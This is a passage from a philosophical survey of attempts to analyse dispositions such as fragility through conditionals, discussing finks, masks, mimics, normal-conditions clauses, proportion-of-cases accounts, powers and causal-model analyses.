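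Lewis could reply that "struck" is always short for a fuller description of the stimulus, including everything outside the cup that would make a difference. Duplicates would then have the same dispositions, because differences in their surroundings would be differences in the stimulus. But if that description can include packing, it can also include sorcerers. The sorcerer's glass would be disposed to break when struck *with no sorcerer watching*, and the simple conditional analysis already gives the correct result without referring to *B*. Choi defends the simple analysis in much this way. He treats finks, masks and mimics alike, as things that a full description of the stimulus excludes, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each.

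Busck Gundersen considered a range of defences, some from Lewis's paper, and similarly concluded that none saves the reformed analysis, because some fail and the rest threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant. One defence would limit how complicated the route from *B* to the response can be. That might exclude the Hater of Styrofoam, but she doubted that anyone could say where the limit lies, and she saw no parallel way to exclude masks.

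Another defence redescribes masks as finks. In Bird's example of the uranium pile, we could treat the pile and its boron rods as a single system. When the rods move in, they change the system's internal arrangement, so perhaps they remove the disposition's causal basis rather than just block its effect. Busck Gundersen granted this for the sake of argument but thought the defence would still fail. It is hard to see how it could help with the packed cup, since the packing is already in place and does not need to move.

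### Schlosser's independence condition

Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* (2018), agreed that masks defeat Lewis's version but thought a different clause could handle them. He argued that when people call a glass fragile, they assume a blow would not also change the glass in some unrelated way. He first replaced Lewis's supposition that the thing keeps *B* with the supposition that *B* and the stimulus are "otherwise independent", meaning that the stimulus would affect *B* only through the process that produces the response. He needed that exception because a breaking glass loses the structure that made it fragile. This first version gives the same verdicts as Lewis's, so it still fails on masks.

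His second step was to include the response:

Something is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it has some intrinsic property *B* in virtue of which it would give *r* if *s* occurred and *B*, *s* and *r* were otherwise independent.

*s* and *B* are otherwise independent if their only connection is that they would interact to bring about *r*, perhaps changing or removing *B* in the process. Schlosser's example is a sorcerer who would put a protective coating on a glass if anyone struck it. The blow would affect the outcome by a second route, through the sorcerer. Without that route, the glass would break when struck, so it is fragile.

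The same method works for some mimics. Toby Handfield and Bird imagined an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade so sensitive that striking the pot would set it off and break the pot. If the route through the grenade is excluded, the pot would survive being struck, so it is not fragile. To get this result, Schlosser had to add that *s* and *B* must bring about the response directly and not in an "indirect and wayward fashion". This requirement suits fragility, but it may be too strict for other dispositions. HIV kills indirectly and is still a lethal virus, so Schlosser would have to explain why its route is not wayward.

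Schlosser's treatment of masks works when the stimulus triggers the interference. Its implications are less clear for the more common kind of mask, which is there all along. Schlosser allowed that a response may depend on background conditions as well as on *s* and *B*. The packed cup needs room to deform before it can shatter. If having room is a background condition, then *B*, *s* and *r* are already otherwise independent in the packed cup. Since the cup would not break, the definition wrongly implies that it is not fragile. Schlosser could instead say that the packing violates independence because it would prevent the response, as he said of a sorcerer who would prevent the breaking by coincidence. But then a lack of oxygen would seem to violate independence too, since it prevents a match from lighting, and it is no longer clear what a background condition is.

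Schlosser argued that his clause is better than a vague "other things being equal" because it specifies which cases to exclude. It does exclude the sorcerer with his coating. But for a piece of wood that won't burn in a vacuum, he suggested that the oxygen might be part of the stimulus, which is the same move Lewis made. To handle the packed cup, he would have to count the packing as interference and the air around a match as background, and his definition gives no way to tell them apart. People usually do so by considering what conditions are normal for cups and matches.

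## Can a "normal conditions" clause save the conditional?

An obvious way to use these expectations is to write them into the definition. On this proposal, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck *under normal conditions*. Mumford and Wolfgang Malzkorn both appealed to normal or ideal conditions in their work on dispositions. With $N(x,t)$ for "conditions around *x* are normal at *t*", the general version is that *x* is disposed at *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if:

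$$(S(x,t)\wedge N(x,t)) > R(x)$$

The clause seems to handle all the standard counterexamples at once, provided that "normal" means something suitable. To decide whether the packed cup is fragile, we consider the nearest situations in which someone strikes it and conditions are normal. Presumably it isn't packed in those situations, so it breaks. The sorcerer isn't watching his glass, so it breaks too. The Hater of Styrofoam is nowhere near the dish, so the dish survives. No electro-fink is attached to the dead wire, so the wire stays dead.

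### Empty or endless

Martin anticipated this repair in his 1994 paper. His version was that if a conductor touched the wire *and other things were equal* (*ceteris paribus*), current would flow. He asked what the added phrase has to exclude. It must exclude finks and also masks, which he did not discuss. But these include sorcerers, circuit-breakers, packing and boron rods, and it is hard to see what they have in common. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, suggests that the only feature they share is making one side of the simple analysis true and the other false. If so, "other things being equal" just means "except where the simple analysis goes wrong".

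If the clause means "unless something stops it", then a steel cup is fragile, because it would break when struck if its strong bonds didn't stop it. Changing the clause to "unless something *outside* the cup stops it" gives the right answer for steel, but it doesn't help with the Hater, who causes a breaking rather than preventing one. If we exclude outside help as well, we exclude the oxygen that a match needs and the hard floor that a falling glass hits. We would have to count the oxygen as normal and the Hater as interference, but the clause was supposed to provide that distinction.

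The alternative is to list the interfering factors. The list would be different for each disposition, and parts of it would be hard to guess. For example, doctors have treated methanol poisoning with ethanol, which competes for the enzyme that turns methanol into more toxic substances. So ethanol belongs on the list for methanol but not for arsenic, and nobody could have known this without knowing some chemistry. Hauska argued in *Dispositions and normal conditions* (2008) that appeals to normal conditions ultimately presuppose that we can specify the interfering factors. If we can, we might as well put them in the definition and leave out the word "normal".

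A long list is not necessarily a fatal problem. Hauska allowed that a definition might become so bloated that people lost interest in the property, but pointed out that a property can be real without being simple enough to grasp easily. A more serious problem is that we need some principle for deciding what goes on the list. The obvious principle is circular. It includes whatever would stop a thing with the disposition from showing it, or make a thing without the disposition seem to have it, so it uses the notion of having the disposition, which is what we were trying to define.

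So the clause is either empty or relies on an endless list that we can complete only by mentioning the disposition. Martin concluded from this only that the conditional could not explain the claim that the wire is live, because someone who did not already understand "live" would not know how to apply the clause. He granted that a conditional with the right clause would be equivalent to that claim.

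Bird showed some sympathy for a "normal conditions" clause in 1998 but had apparently given up on it by 2004. Bird (2005) even treated the exceptions as an advantage, since they could explain why some laws of nature hold only when other things are equal.

### Habits with permissible exceptions

Michael Fara tried to allow for exceptions without using a conditional. On his view, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it *does* respond when the stimulus occurs. This "does" is *habitual*, as in "Peter sings when he's in the shower", which can be true even if Peter sometimes showers in silence. Fara thought "normally" did not quite capture what habituals express, and proposed instead that a habitual is true if and only if every exception to it is *permissible*.

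Fara also had to say which exceptions count. If only actual exceptions counted, "This toaster oven crushes oranges when it's switched on" would be true of an oven that nobody ever switches on, much as the burnt match was classed as soluble. So he looked at the nearest situations in which the stimulus occurs.

Yli-Vakkuri argued that Fara had brought back the *ceteris paribus* conditional under another name. Leave the nearest situations aside for a moment, and let *c* range over cases, with $S(c)$ for "the stimulus occurs in *c*", $R(c)$ for "the response occurs in *c*" and $P(c)$ for "*c* is a permissible exception". These two statements are logically equivalent:

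$$\forall c\,[(S(c)\wedge\neg R(c))\supset P(c)]$$

$$\forall c\,[\neg P(c)\supset(S(c)\supset R(c))]$$

The first is Fara's condition that whenever the stimulus occurs without the response, the exception is permissible. The second is that, apart from permissible exceptions, the response occurs if the stimulus does. Once we add the nearest situations back in, the "if" in the second condition becomes a counterfactual. The result is the simple conditional plus a set of exceptions, and we still don't know which exceptions are permissible.

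Even if people understand habituals well without a theory of them, Fara's definition faces an objection. In Yli-Vakkuri's example, Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home from work, but her roommates confiscate her cigarettes every time. It isn't true that Mary smokes when she gets home, so Fara's definition implies that she is not disposed to. This seems to me a good objection, because people tolerate exceptions to a habitual only while the pattern it describes otherwise holds.

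### What is normal for a packed glass?

Perhaps we can define "normal" without mentioning dispositions. Imagine glasses so thin that the factory packs each one as it comes off the line. They stay packed in transit and storage, and many go out of fashion and end up as scrap without anyone unwrapping them. The glasses are clearly fragile, which is why the factory packs them.

If normal conditions are the statistically usual ones, these glasses are not fragile, because they are usually in packing, where a blow would not break them. If we instead count what is usual for glasses in general, the result depends on how other people store theirs. If every manufacturer adopted the same packing, all glasses would stop being fragile, even though the glass itself had not changed. Some dispositions also need very unusual conditions. Hauska cites temperatures of about 1 kelvin in the coldest known place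 in nature and 10⁻¹⁰ kelvin in a laboratory. A metal that behaves in a special way only at the lower temperature would never do so under conditions that are usual anywhere.

The designer's intentions look more promising, but it is unclear which of them settles the normal conditions for *being struck*. She meant people to drink from the glass, which requires unpacking it. She also meant it to be packed on the lorry, where she expected most of the blows, and she presumably did not intend anyone to strike it at the table. Some fragile things, such as icicles, also have no designer.

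For living things, natural selection can partly take the place of a designer. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan used "Normal", with a capital N, for the conditions that help to explain how a trait performed its function in the past, when performing it led to the trait's being reproduced. These conditions need not be common. Most sperm never reach an egg, but meeting one is still part of the Normal conditions for what sperm do. Millikan's account also extends to artefacts that people copy because earlier ones worked. But people kept making glasses because they hold drinks, not because they break, so the account gives Normal conditions for holding a drink and none for breaking. The packing's function does involve blows, but the packing performs it when the glass survives. Millikan was explaining functions, and many dispositions are not functions.

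Fourth, the speaker's context might supply the conditions. A packer who writes "fragile" on a box of glasses is thinking of what would happen to them without enough protection, so what she writes is true. A driver who asks whether he can stack the boxes wants to know about the glasses as packed, so the answer "They're not fragile like that" may also be true. Vetter (2013) notes in *Multi-track dispositions* that what counts as fragile in aeronautics may not in ordinary life.

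This account fits how people talk better than the others do, and it doesn't imply that the glass changes when the conversation does. The packer and the driver are using one word for different properties. But the packer knows to set the packing aside because it keeps fragile things from breaking. Context can explain how she gets her meaning across, but it doesn't define fragility for someone who lacks the idea. It also gives little guidance when nobody has settled which conditions matter.

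### Keeping the conditional without a full definition

Mellor's *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions* (2000) replaces simple conditionals with reduction sentences, the form Carnap used for "soluble". These handle finks but not masks, so the packed cup would still need a further clause. They also can't replace the word "fragile", but that is a drawback only for someone who wants a definition that eliminates it.

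Jesse Steinberg defended the *ceteris paribus* clause. In the formulation Vetter quotes, an object is disposed to respond in certain conditions if and only if, were those conditions to obtain, it would respond *ceteris paribus*. Steinberg accepted that no human could write the clause out in full, but he did not think this made it useless. People understand the claim that the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, even though the illusion may not work for everyone.

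Alan Steinberg is right that a clause can have a meaning even if nobody can spell it out. But this doesn't answer Martin, who had already granted that the equivalence might hold. They disagree partly about what an analysis is for. Steinberg's formula may be true, and even useful to someone who already knows what dispositions are, but it doesn't reduce them to anything else. He has also suggested that causal notions could help spell out the clause and so answer the charge that it is vacuous or hopelessly vague. Such an account would have to explain, in causal terms alone, why the packing around a glass counts as interference and the air around a match does not.

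### Is the packed glass disposed to break when struck?

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen (a different philosopher from Busck Gundersen) defended the simple analysis by rejecting the usual description of the examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but is not disposed to break when struck. The simple analysis gives both results, since the glass would break if struck unpacked but would not break if struck now, while packed.

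The same distinction applies to mimics. Near the Hater, a styrofoam dish is disposed to break when struck, but it is not disposed to break when struck in his absence. Each example involves two dispositions, each of which matches its own conditional. On this view, the counterexamples seem to work only because people pair one disposition with the other's conditional.

To explain why the packed glass still counts as fragile, Choi (2006), in *The simple vs. reformed conditional analysis of dispositions*, proposed that "fragile" has its own specific stimulus and response. The stimulus is something like a blow without finks or masks, and the response is breaking by a direct and standard process. Lewis had already specified the response this way to deal with the Hater. Choi argued that if Lewis could do this to protect his reformed analysis, defenders of the simple analysis could do it too, and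 their analysis does not need an intrinsic property *B*.

Choi's description of the packed glass is less odd than it sounds. Someone might say, "You can knock it, it won't break in all that wrapping." People feel sure that the glass is fragile, but they have much weaker intuitions about whether it is "disposed at noon to break when struck", a phrase that Hájek notes no one uses outside philosophy. The view implies that a packed glass and its unpacked duplicate have different dispositions, but the examples of the key and the soldier already suggest that this is possible.

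Hájek agrees with Choi about the sorcerer's glass but finds a gap in Choi's argument. Even if the glass is disposed to break when struck with no sorcerer present, it might also be disposed to break when struck with one present. Hájek denies this because the glass is receptive to the spell, and so is disposed to turn sturdy. That reason applies to finks, which change the object, but not to masks like packing, which doesn't change the cup. For masks, a defender has to rely on the surroundings alone, as Hájek does when he says that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not. This won't persuade someone who thinks the match in the vacuum has only lost its opportunity to light.

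Cheng, in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, objected that Choi had only moved the problem. The conditional no longer needs a *ceteris paribus* clause, but the translation of "fragile" now needs a list of everything the blow must be free from. Choi called this "a nontrivial and indeed hard problem". Cheng doubted that anyone could complete the list without using the concept of fragility, which would make the account circular in the way Martin had described.

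Cheng made a similar objection to Gundersen, who had argued that a counterfactual requires only a causal link that typically holds in "standard, or better, sufficiently nearby environments". Gundersen admitted that it is hard to say which environments these are but insisted that the standard is objective. Cheng replied that if Gundersen leaves the standard unspecified, we can't tell whether the conditional is true, and if he specifies it, he risks presupposing the disposition. Replacing "standard" with "nearby" doesn't obviously help, because the environments nearest to a packed glass are ones in which it is still packed.

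One response is to stop trying to translate "fragile" into an explicit disposition. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exception* reports that Choi and Gundersen deny that everyday dispositions can be analysed this way. The simple analysis would then cover only dispositions with a fully stated stimulus, and it would need no list. This largely avoids Cheng's objection, but the analysis would no longer explain what it is for a glass to be fragile.

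### The block with a weak corner

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argued in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that single conditionals fail even when nothing interferes. They called Lewis and Choi's approach "getting specific", and made the conditions about as specific as they can be. *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter 2011) explains that "fragile" might then stand for a disposition to break when dropped on Earth from one metre, through a substance with a density of 1.2 kg/m³ (roughly that of air), onto a surface of a stated hardness. Conditions this detailed exclude any packing.

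A concrete block might withstand enormous forces but have an *Achilles' heel*. If it lands on one particular corner with exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it apart. Suppose it hangs from a crane one metre above a hard floor, with that corner pointing down at that angle. If the rope snapped, the block would break, so the conditional is true. The air, the floor and the height are all ordinary, and there is no sorcerer or grenade. The normal-conditions proposal therefore implies that the block is fragile, but nobody would call it that.

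A defender could add that the angle must be normal too, but someone could drop a block at any angle, and this one stands out only because the block is sturdy at all the others. If we exclude it for that reason, we are using our knowledge that the block is not fragile to decide which conditions are normal.

The reverse case is a delicate crystal glass that happens to survive one exact kind of fall. If we specify that fall, the conditional also gives the wrong result, because it counts the glass as not fragile. Being fragile therefore takes more than satisfying one precise conditional, but it doesn't require satisfying all of them. Manley and Wasserman concluded that whether a thing is fragile depends on how many such conditionals are true of it.

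Making the stimulus more general creates a different problem. Vetter points out that a fragile vase might break when someone hits it, drops it or sings at it, or when its temperature changes. Suppose we call all of these "stress" and say that a fragile thing would break if stressed. People are careful not to hit a fragile vase, but they may carry it into a colder room without worrying. The nearest situation in which the vase is stressed may therefore be one where it gets slightly colder and doesn't break. A *ceteris paribus* clause doesn't help, because nothing has interfered with the vase and it just hasn't undergone the kind of stress that would break it.

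### Glasses that might survive

Hájek's examples are even more ordinary. He calls a disposition *minkish* if a thing has it but *might not* show it when the stimulus comes. Suppose that a glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is fragile, but Hájek denies that it *would* break if struck, because it might survive. Some philosophers think there is a fact about what the glass would do, even if nobody can know it. To answer them, he supposes that someone strikes the glass and it survives by luck. The conditional is then false on the usual accounts, because the glass was struck and did not break, but the glass was fragile all along.

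A glass can also be minkish without chance being involved. It might have a strong spot covering a tenth of its surface, so that a blow there leaves it whole and a blow anywhere else shatters it. So it is not enough to say that a fragile thing would *probably* break if struck, because the chance of breaking would be close to zero if the blow landed on the strong spot.

Lewis's reformed analysis fails here too, because it requires the blow and the glass's structure to cause a breaking, and the glass does not break.

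Choi (2008) accepted the consequence that Hájek finds objectionable, that a thing cannot be disposed to break when struck, be struck, and not break. Hájek replied that hardly anything would then have a disposition, since quantum mechanics seems to leave almost any object some minute chance of behaving bizarrely. This quantum version of his argument may prove too much. As Vetter notes, citing John Hawthorne, the same minute chances threaten ordinary counterfactuals such as "If I had dropped the plate, it would have landed on the floor", so they are a problem for everyone who uses counterfactuals. The examples of the strong spot and the 10% chance of survival are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on quantum mechanics.

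These cases are also hard to exclude as abnormal. The glass stands in an ordinary room, someone strikes it in an ordinary way, and it doesn't break. If the only abnormal thing is that the glass survived, then "it would break under normal conditions" only means "it would break unless it didn't".

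## Can dispositions be defined without a single conditional?

A fragile glass can survive a few blows, and a sturdy block can break under one freak blow. A definition based only on what would happen in one kind of situation will therefore misclassify some objects, however carefully someone chooses the situation. Several philosophers have instead linked dispositions to what happens across many situations and allowed for exceptions. Others have concluded that dispositions can't be defined at all.

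### Habits

Fara's habitual sentences, such as "it breaks when struck", allow for exceptions, so a glass can be fragile even if it once survived a blow in its packing. They also don't have to mention a stimulus. Fara pointed out that a drainpipe may be disposed to leak, and a person to stutter, although no particular kind of event sets either of them off. The habitual "the drainpipe leaks" describes such a disposition without the triggering event that a conditional would need after its "if".

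Mary, whose roommates always take her cigarettes, is still a problem for Fara, and so is a glass that is always kept in packing. One could reply with Quine's suggestion that a thing has a disposition if it belongs to a natural kind whose members show the response. The packed glass would then be fragile because glasses break when struck, even if this one never will. This doesn't help with Mary, because smoking after work is her own habit and not typical of human beings. It also wrongly counts a specially toughened glass as fragile, unless toughened glasses form a kind of their own. If kinds are that narrow, what matters is the internal structure that distinguishes them, which is Lewis's causal basis again.

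Habituals are also not much use for comparing dispositions. A wine glass is more fragile than a flowerpot, but "It breaks when struck" may be true of both.

### Counting cases

Comparisons were one of the five problems that Manley and Wasserman raised for conditionals in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, along with Achilles' heels. A conditional is either true of a thing or not, and it can't be truer of one glass than of another. They thought that one glass is more fragile than another because it would break in more of the relevant conditions. Their analysis is:

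Something is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* in some suitable proportion of *s*-cases.

An *s*-case is a scenario that specifies everything causally relevant to the response. For a blow, this includes its force and angle, the temperature, whether the object is packed, and whether a sorcerer is nearby. What counts as a suitable proportion depends partly on the disposition and partly on the conversation. In one of their examples, which Vetter discusses, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening even though he would do so on only about a third of evenings.

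Each case specifies its own packing, so it doesn't matter whether the glass is in packing now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 cases of striking and that all of them count equally. In 50 of them, packing surrounds the thing. In another 800 the blow lands on its bare side, and in the remaining 150 on its bare rim. We can compare a thin goblet with a toughened tumbler:

- The goblet would break in 720 of the side cases, 30 of the rim cases and none of the packed ones, or 750 in all.
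- The tumbler would break in 160 of the side cases, 140 of the rim cases and none of the packed ones, or 300 in all.

If the standard in a conversation is breaking in at least half of the cases, the goblet is disposed to break when struck and the tumbler is not. The cases in which the goblet is packed make little difference, since they lower its proportion only from 79% to 75%. Finks and mimics also make little difference, because a sorcerer protects the glass in only a few cases and the Hater of Styrofoam is near the dish in only a few.

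But perhaps the cases should not all count equally. A knock from an elbow seems more relevant than a blow from a meteorite. Let $w_i$ be the weight of case *i*, and let $b_i$ be 1 if the thing would break in that case and 0 if it would not. The proportion is then:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Changing the weights can change the result considerably:

| Weights | Total weight | Goblet breaks | Tumbler breaks |
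|---|---|---|---|
| Every case counts 1 | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 300 (30%) |
| Packed cases count 19, others 1 | 1,900 | 750 (39%) | 300 (16%) |
| Rim cases count 10, others 1 | 2,350 | 1,020 (43%) | 1,560 (66%) |

Changing the weights of the cases can change the result even when both glasses stay the same. If the packed cases have half the total weight, the goblet is no longer disposed to break when struck. If the rim cases count for more, the tumbler becomes more fragile than the goblet.

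The change of order may be harmless, since someone who stacks glasses by their rims all day has good reason to call the tumblers fragile. The effect of the packed cases is more worrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists closeness to the actual world among the factors supposed to affect a case's weight. But if a goblet is packed, the closest cases are ones in which it is packed. If closeness matters enough, packing the goblet could stop it being fragile, which is the result the analysis was meant to avoid. If closeness doesn't matter, something else has to explain why packed cases get so little weight, even for glasses that factories always pack.

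### Infinitely many blows

We also can't count the cases, because force and angle vary continuously and so there are infinitely many. The usual way of comparing the sizes of infinite sets doesn't help, because there are as many speeds between 0 and 1 metre per second as between 0 and 10. We can pair each speed in the smaller range with the speed ten times as great.

If we measure the range of cases instead of counting them, the answer depends on the scale. Suppose that a 2 kg hammer can hit a glass at any speed up to 10 metres per second, and that the glass breaks at speeds above 5. The hammer's energy in joules is the square of its speed, so it runs up to 100 joules, and the glass breaks above 25. The blows that break the glass therefore cover half the range of speeds but three-quarters of the range of energies. If the suitable proportion is 60%, the glass is disposed to break when we measure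 by energy but not when we measure by speed.

If one glass would break under every blow that would break another, and under further blows as well, it is at least as fragile however the blows are weighted. But the goblet and the tumbler have different weak points, as presumably do most pairs of things, so comparing them depends on the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions whether ordinary speakers, who compare fragile things without difficulty, could know a standard for measuring infinite sets of cases.

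### A glass that might survive any blow

The goblet example depends on the assumption that in each case a thing either would break or would not. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every case. Like Hájek's glass with a 90% chance of breaking, it is clearly fragile, but on the usual account of counterfactuals, the proportion of cases in which it *would* break is zero.

Manley and Wasserman considered changing "would" to "would probably". Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for how probable the breaking must be and another for how many cases must meet that standard. On one reading, the new wording also seems to describe a disposition to have a high *chance* of breaking. She prefers to make the cases even more specific, so that each is an entire possible world centred on the object at a certain time. Each world includes its own future, so the object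 either breaks in it or does not, even if the breaking is a matter of chance. The object breaks in about 99% of these worlds, as it should.

However, this makes the conditionals redundant, because "If the glass were in this situation, in which it breaks, it would break" is trivially true. The analysis now measures only how many possible situations the glass breaks in.

### What a thing can do

Vetter also asks what the proportion has to be suitable for. Some people are talkative in every mood and any company, so their disposition has no particular stimulus. Manley and Wasserman said that such a person would talk in a suitable proportion of all situations. But if fragility works like this, the proportion must be tiny, because in most possible situations nothing disturbs a glass. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it,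 but in less than 1% of all cases. A "suitable" proportion could therefore be almost anything from nearly none to nearly all. The obvious way to choose a figure is to pick one that makes the claim about the disposition true, but then the analysis doesn't explain the claim.

Vetter defines every disposition by its manifestation alone, without a stimulus, so to be fragile is, roughly, to be *able* to break. Ordinary language gives her some support, since words like "fragile" and "soluble" don't mention a stimulus. The linguist Angelika Kratzer had already treated *zerbrechlich*, the German for "fragile", as a word for a kind of possibility. In Vetter's later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, and it is more disposed to break than another thing if it breaks in more of them.

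Masks are much less of a problem on this view. A packed glass can break, because in some possible situations someone unpacks it and drops it. The definition doesn't imply that the glass would break if it were struck now, so a packed glass that survives a blow is not a counterexample.

But almost anything can break, even a steel cup in a strong enough press, so fragility has to be a matter of *how* possible breaking is. To say how possible it is, we have to measure a proportion of infinitely many cases, as before, and the cases are now even more varied.

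Leaving out the stimulus also loses information. Two people may sneeze equally often, one near flowers and the other near cats. Vetter acknowledges that it is difficult for her to account for "disposed to sneeze when near flowers" and for how knowing about dispositions guides what people do. She replies to the second difficulty that people know both that a glass is fragile and that dropping things typically makes them break. This is plausible for glasses because they are so familiar, but less plausible for an irascible stranger, because to avoid upsetting him we need to know what upsets him in particular.

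Vetter's *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* also develops an account on which dispositions explain what is possible. If she is right, we can't explain what a disposition is by listing possible situations, although we might still use them to measure how strong it is.

### Powers as basic

Martin had already concluded that dispositions can't be reduced to anything else. Schrenk reports that philosophers who hold this view used counterexamples like Martin's to argue that no counterfactual analysis can succeed. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish having a disposition from having a power. It is relatively uncontroversial that a glass has a disposition, since this means only that it is disposed in a certain way. A power is a proposed property that explains why the glass behaves as it does, so someone can agree that the glass is fragile and still doubt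 that there are powers.

Many powers theorists believe that the most basic properties in nature are powers. Handfield, in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, gives the example of mass. On this view, mass *essentially* makes a thing resist acceleration and attract other masses, so a property that did neither would not be mass, and the laws about mass could not have been different. Followers of David Hume object that nature contains no necessary connections of this kind. Some powers theorists reply that quantum mechanics does include some, between widely separated regions of space.

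On this view, the packed cup is not a counterexample, because there is no definition for it to refute. The cup has the power to break, and the packing stops it from breaking. But a steel cup in the same packing would also survive a blow, and we still want to know why only the first cup has the power. Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, point out that every theory has to account for masks and finks, whether or not it tries to reduce dispositions. They cite Troy Cross, who observed that conditionals are a standard way of finding out about dispositions. A powers theorist can accept this and treat "it would break if struck" as good evidence of fragility rather than its definition. But it is good evidence only when nothing is interfering, and a powers theorist still has to explain what counts as interference.

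The failure of the definitions so far is also fairly weak evidence that no definition is possible. Handfield compares dispositions with causation, which many philosophers have tried to define by saying that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and smashes it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have smashed the bottle anyway, so on this definition her throw was not the cause, although it obviously was. Handfield argues that because the counterexamples are so similar, a correct account of either causation or dispositions would probably help explain the other.

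### Drawing the causes

Some recent accounts follow this suggestion by borrowing the methods that scientists and philosophers use to model causes. They take causal relations for granted and use them to describe dispositions. For a cup, the relevant causes are:

```
stimulus (S) ───┐
                │
basis (B) ──────┼───► response (R)
                │
mask (M) ───────┘
```

Each arrow means that one thing directly affects another. A letter has the value 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent. The way they combine is:

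$$R \Leftarrow S \times B \times (1-M)$$

The sign $\Leftarrow$ means that the value on the left depends causally on the values on the right, and not the other way round. If someone strikes an unpacked fragile cup, *R* is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the cup breaks. If the cup is packed, *R* is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and it survives. *R* is also 0 for a packed steel cup, because it lacks the basis. So we can't find out which cups are fragile by striking them while they are packed.

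The graph for a fink has an extra arrow from the stimulus to the basis. For the live wire with a circuit-breaker, $B \Leftarrow 1-S$, so contact removes the basis. For the dead wire with an electro-fink, $B \Leftarrow S$, so contact supplies the basis.

Gebharter and Fischer add probabilities to graphs of this kind, although their own graph for a packed glass has no separate place for the basis. The result is a *causal Bayes net*. In such a model, once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that can tell us anything more about it are its own effects. The model also distinguishes observing that something has happened from making it happen, which they write as "do". In simplified form, they hold that things of a certain type are disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if there is some context *c* in which:

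$$P(R=1 \mid do(S=1,\,c)) > P(R=1 \mid do(c))$$

A context here is a set of fixed values for other variables, such as "no packing". Dropping a glass makes it more likely to break when it is unpacked, though not when it is packed, so a packed glass is still disposed to break when dropped. Hájek's glass isn't a counterexample to the analysis either, since the stimulus only has to raise the probability of the response. The analysis also makes dispositions easier to investigate, because researchers can look for them with the standard methods for discovering causes.

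But the analysis has some odd results. Striking a styrofoam dish makes it more likely to break if the Hater is free to react, so styrofoam is fragile. Touching Martin's dead wire makes a current more likely when the electro-fink is on, so the wire was conductive all along. Gebharter and Fischer accept both results and conclude that finks are really a kind of mask. They also suggest that a rubber ball is both elastic and fragile at every temperature, but shows its fragility only when deep-frozen. This may be tolerable for the ball, but an electrician needs to know whether a wire is live now, not whether some device could make it live.

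These results arise because the stimulus has to raise the probability of the manifestation in only one context. Ordinary carbon steel becomes brittle when very cold, so a steel cup in a warm kitchen would count as disposed to break when struck. Gebharter and Fischer could require the stimulus to raise the probability in a suitable proportion of contexts, but they would then need to weight the contexts, as Manley and Wasserman need to weight their cases.

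Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations like the one for the cup. His example is a buoyant object tied to a weight that keeps it from rising in a liquid. In his equation, being buoyant replaces *B* and being tied to the weight replaces *M*. He proposes that a thing is buoyant if and only if "it rises $\Leftarrow$ it is in a liquid" is a *special case* of the true equation for its rising. A special case is what remains after we fix the values of some variables. If we set *B* to 1 and *M* to 0, the equation reduces to $R \Leftarrow S$.

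One equation can also stand for many conditionals. The equation $R \Leftarrow S$ implies that the object would rise in a liquid and that it would not rise otherwise. The second conditional excludes a stone that someone is already hauling up on a fishing line, which would rise with or without a liquid. If we measure the density of the liquid and the speed of rising, a single equation covers infinitely many conditionals. Vetter complained that so many conditionals would make a definition unmanageable, but Friend replies that this is not a serious problem when one simple formula connects them.

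Taken literally, though, the special-case clause seems to attribute dispositions to things that lack them. The full equation is also true of an ordinary stone, for which *B* is 0. If we can set *B* to 1, the equation again reduces to $R \Leftarrow S$, and the stone counts as buoyant. It would be safer to change only the surroundings and keep *B* at whatever value it had before the stimulus. This gives the right answers about the stone and both of Martin's wires. It resembles Lewis's supposition that the basis stays in place, except that we can also remove the mask.

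Mimics still need separate treatment, because we could also change the surroundings by adding the Hater of Styrofoam. Friend's own example is an object that is not buoyant but is pushed upwards by a chemical reaction with the liquid. To exclude such cases, he adds a condition about the process that produces the response.

Friend also considers the objection that his analysis is trivial, since it seems to mean only that a buoyant thing rises unless something else affects whether it rises. He replies that it isn't trivial, because the stimulus remains one of the causes even when a mask prevents the usual response. For example, a buoyant object tied to a weight doesn't rise, but it still pulls on the string.

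## Does a capacity still act when other causes cancel its effect?

A buoyant object held down by a string does not rise, and methanol in a patient who has also drunk ethanol does not have its usual effect either. But the object still pulls on the string, whereas the ethanol keeps the patient's body from turning the methanol into anything very harmful. We miss this difference if we describe a disposition only by its final response.

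In an 1836 essay on the method of political economy, John Stuart Mill treated causes as still acting when other causes counteract them. He held that all heavy bodies *tend* to fall, even those that seem to be exceptions, such as a balloon. The balloon tends to fall too, but the air resists it, and its motion is the joint result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) quotes his conclusion: "There are not a law and an exception to that law". There are two laws, and both may act in every case. Mill thought economists should likewise study causes one at a time and then combine them. They could begin by treating people as if they wanted only wealth, although he added that no economist was ever absurd enough to believe this.

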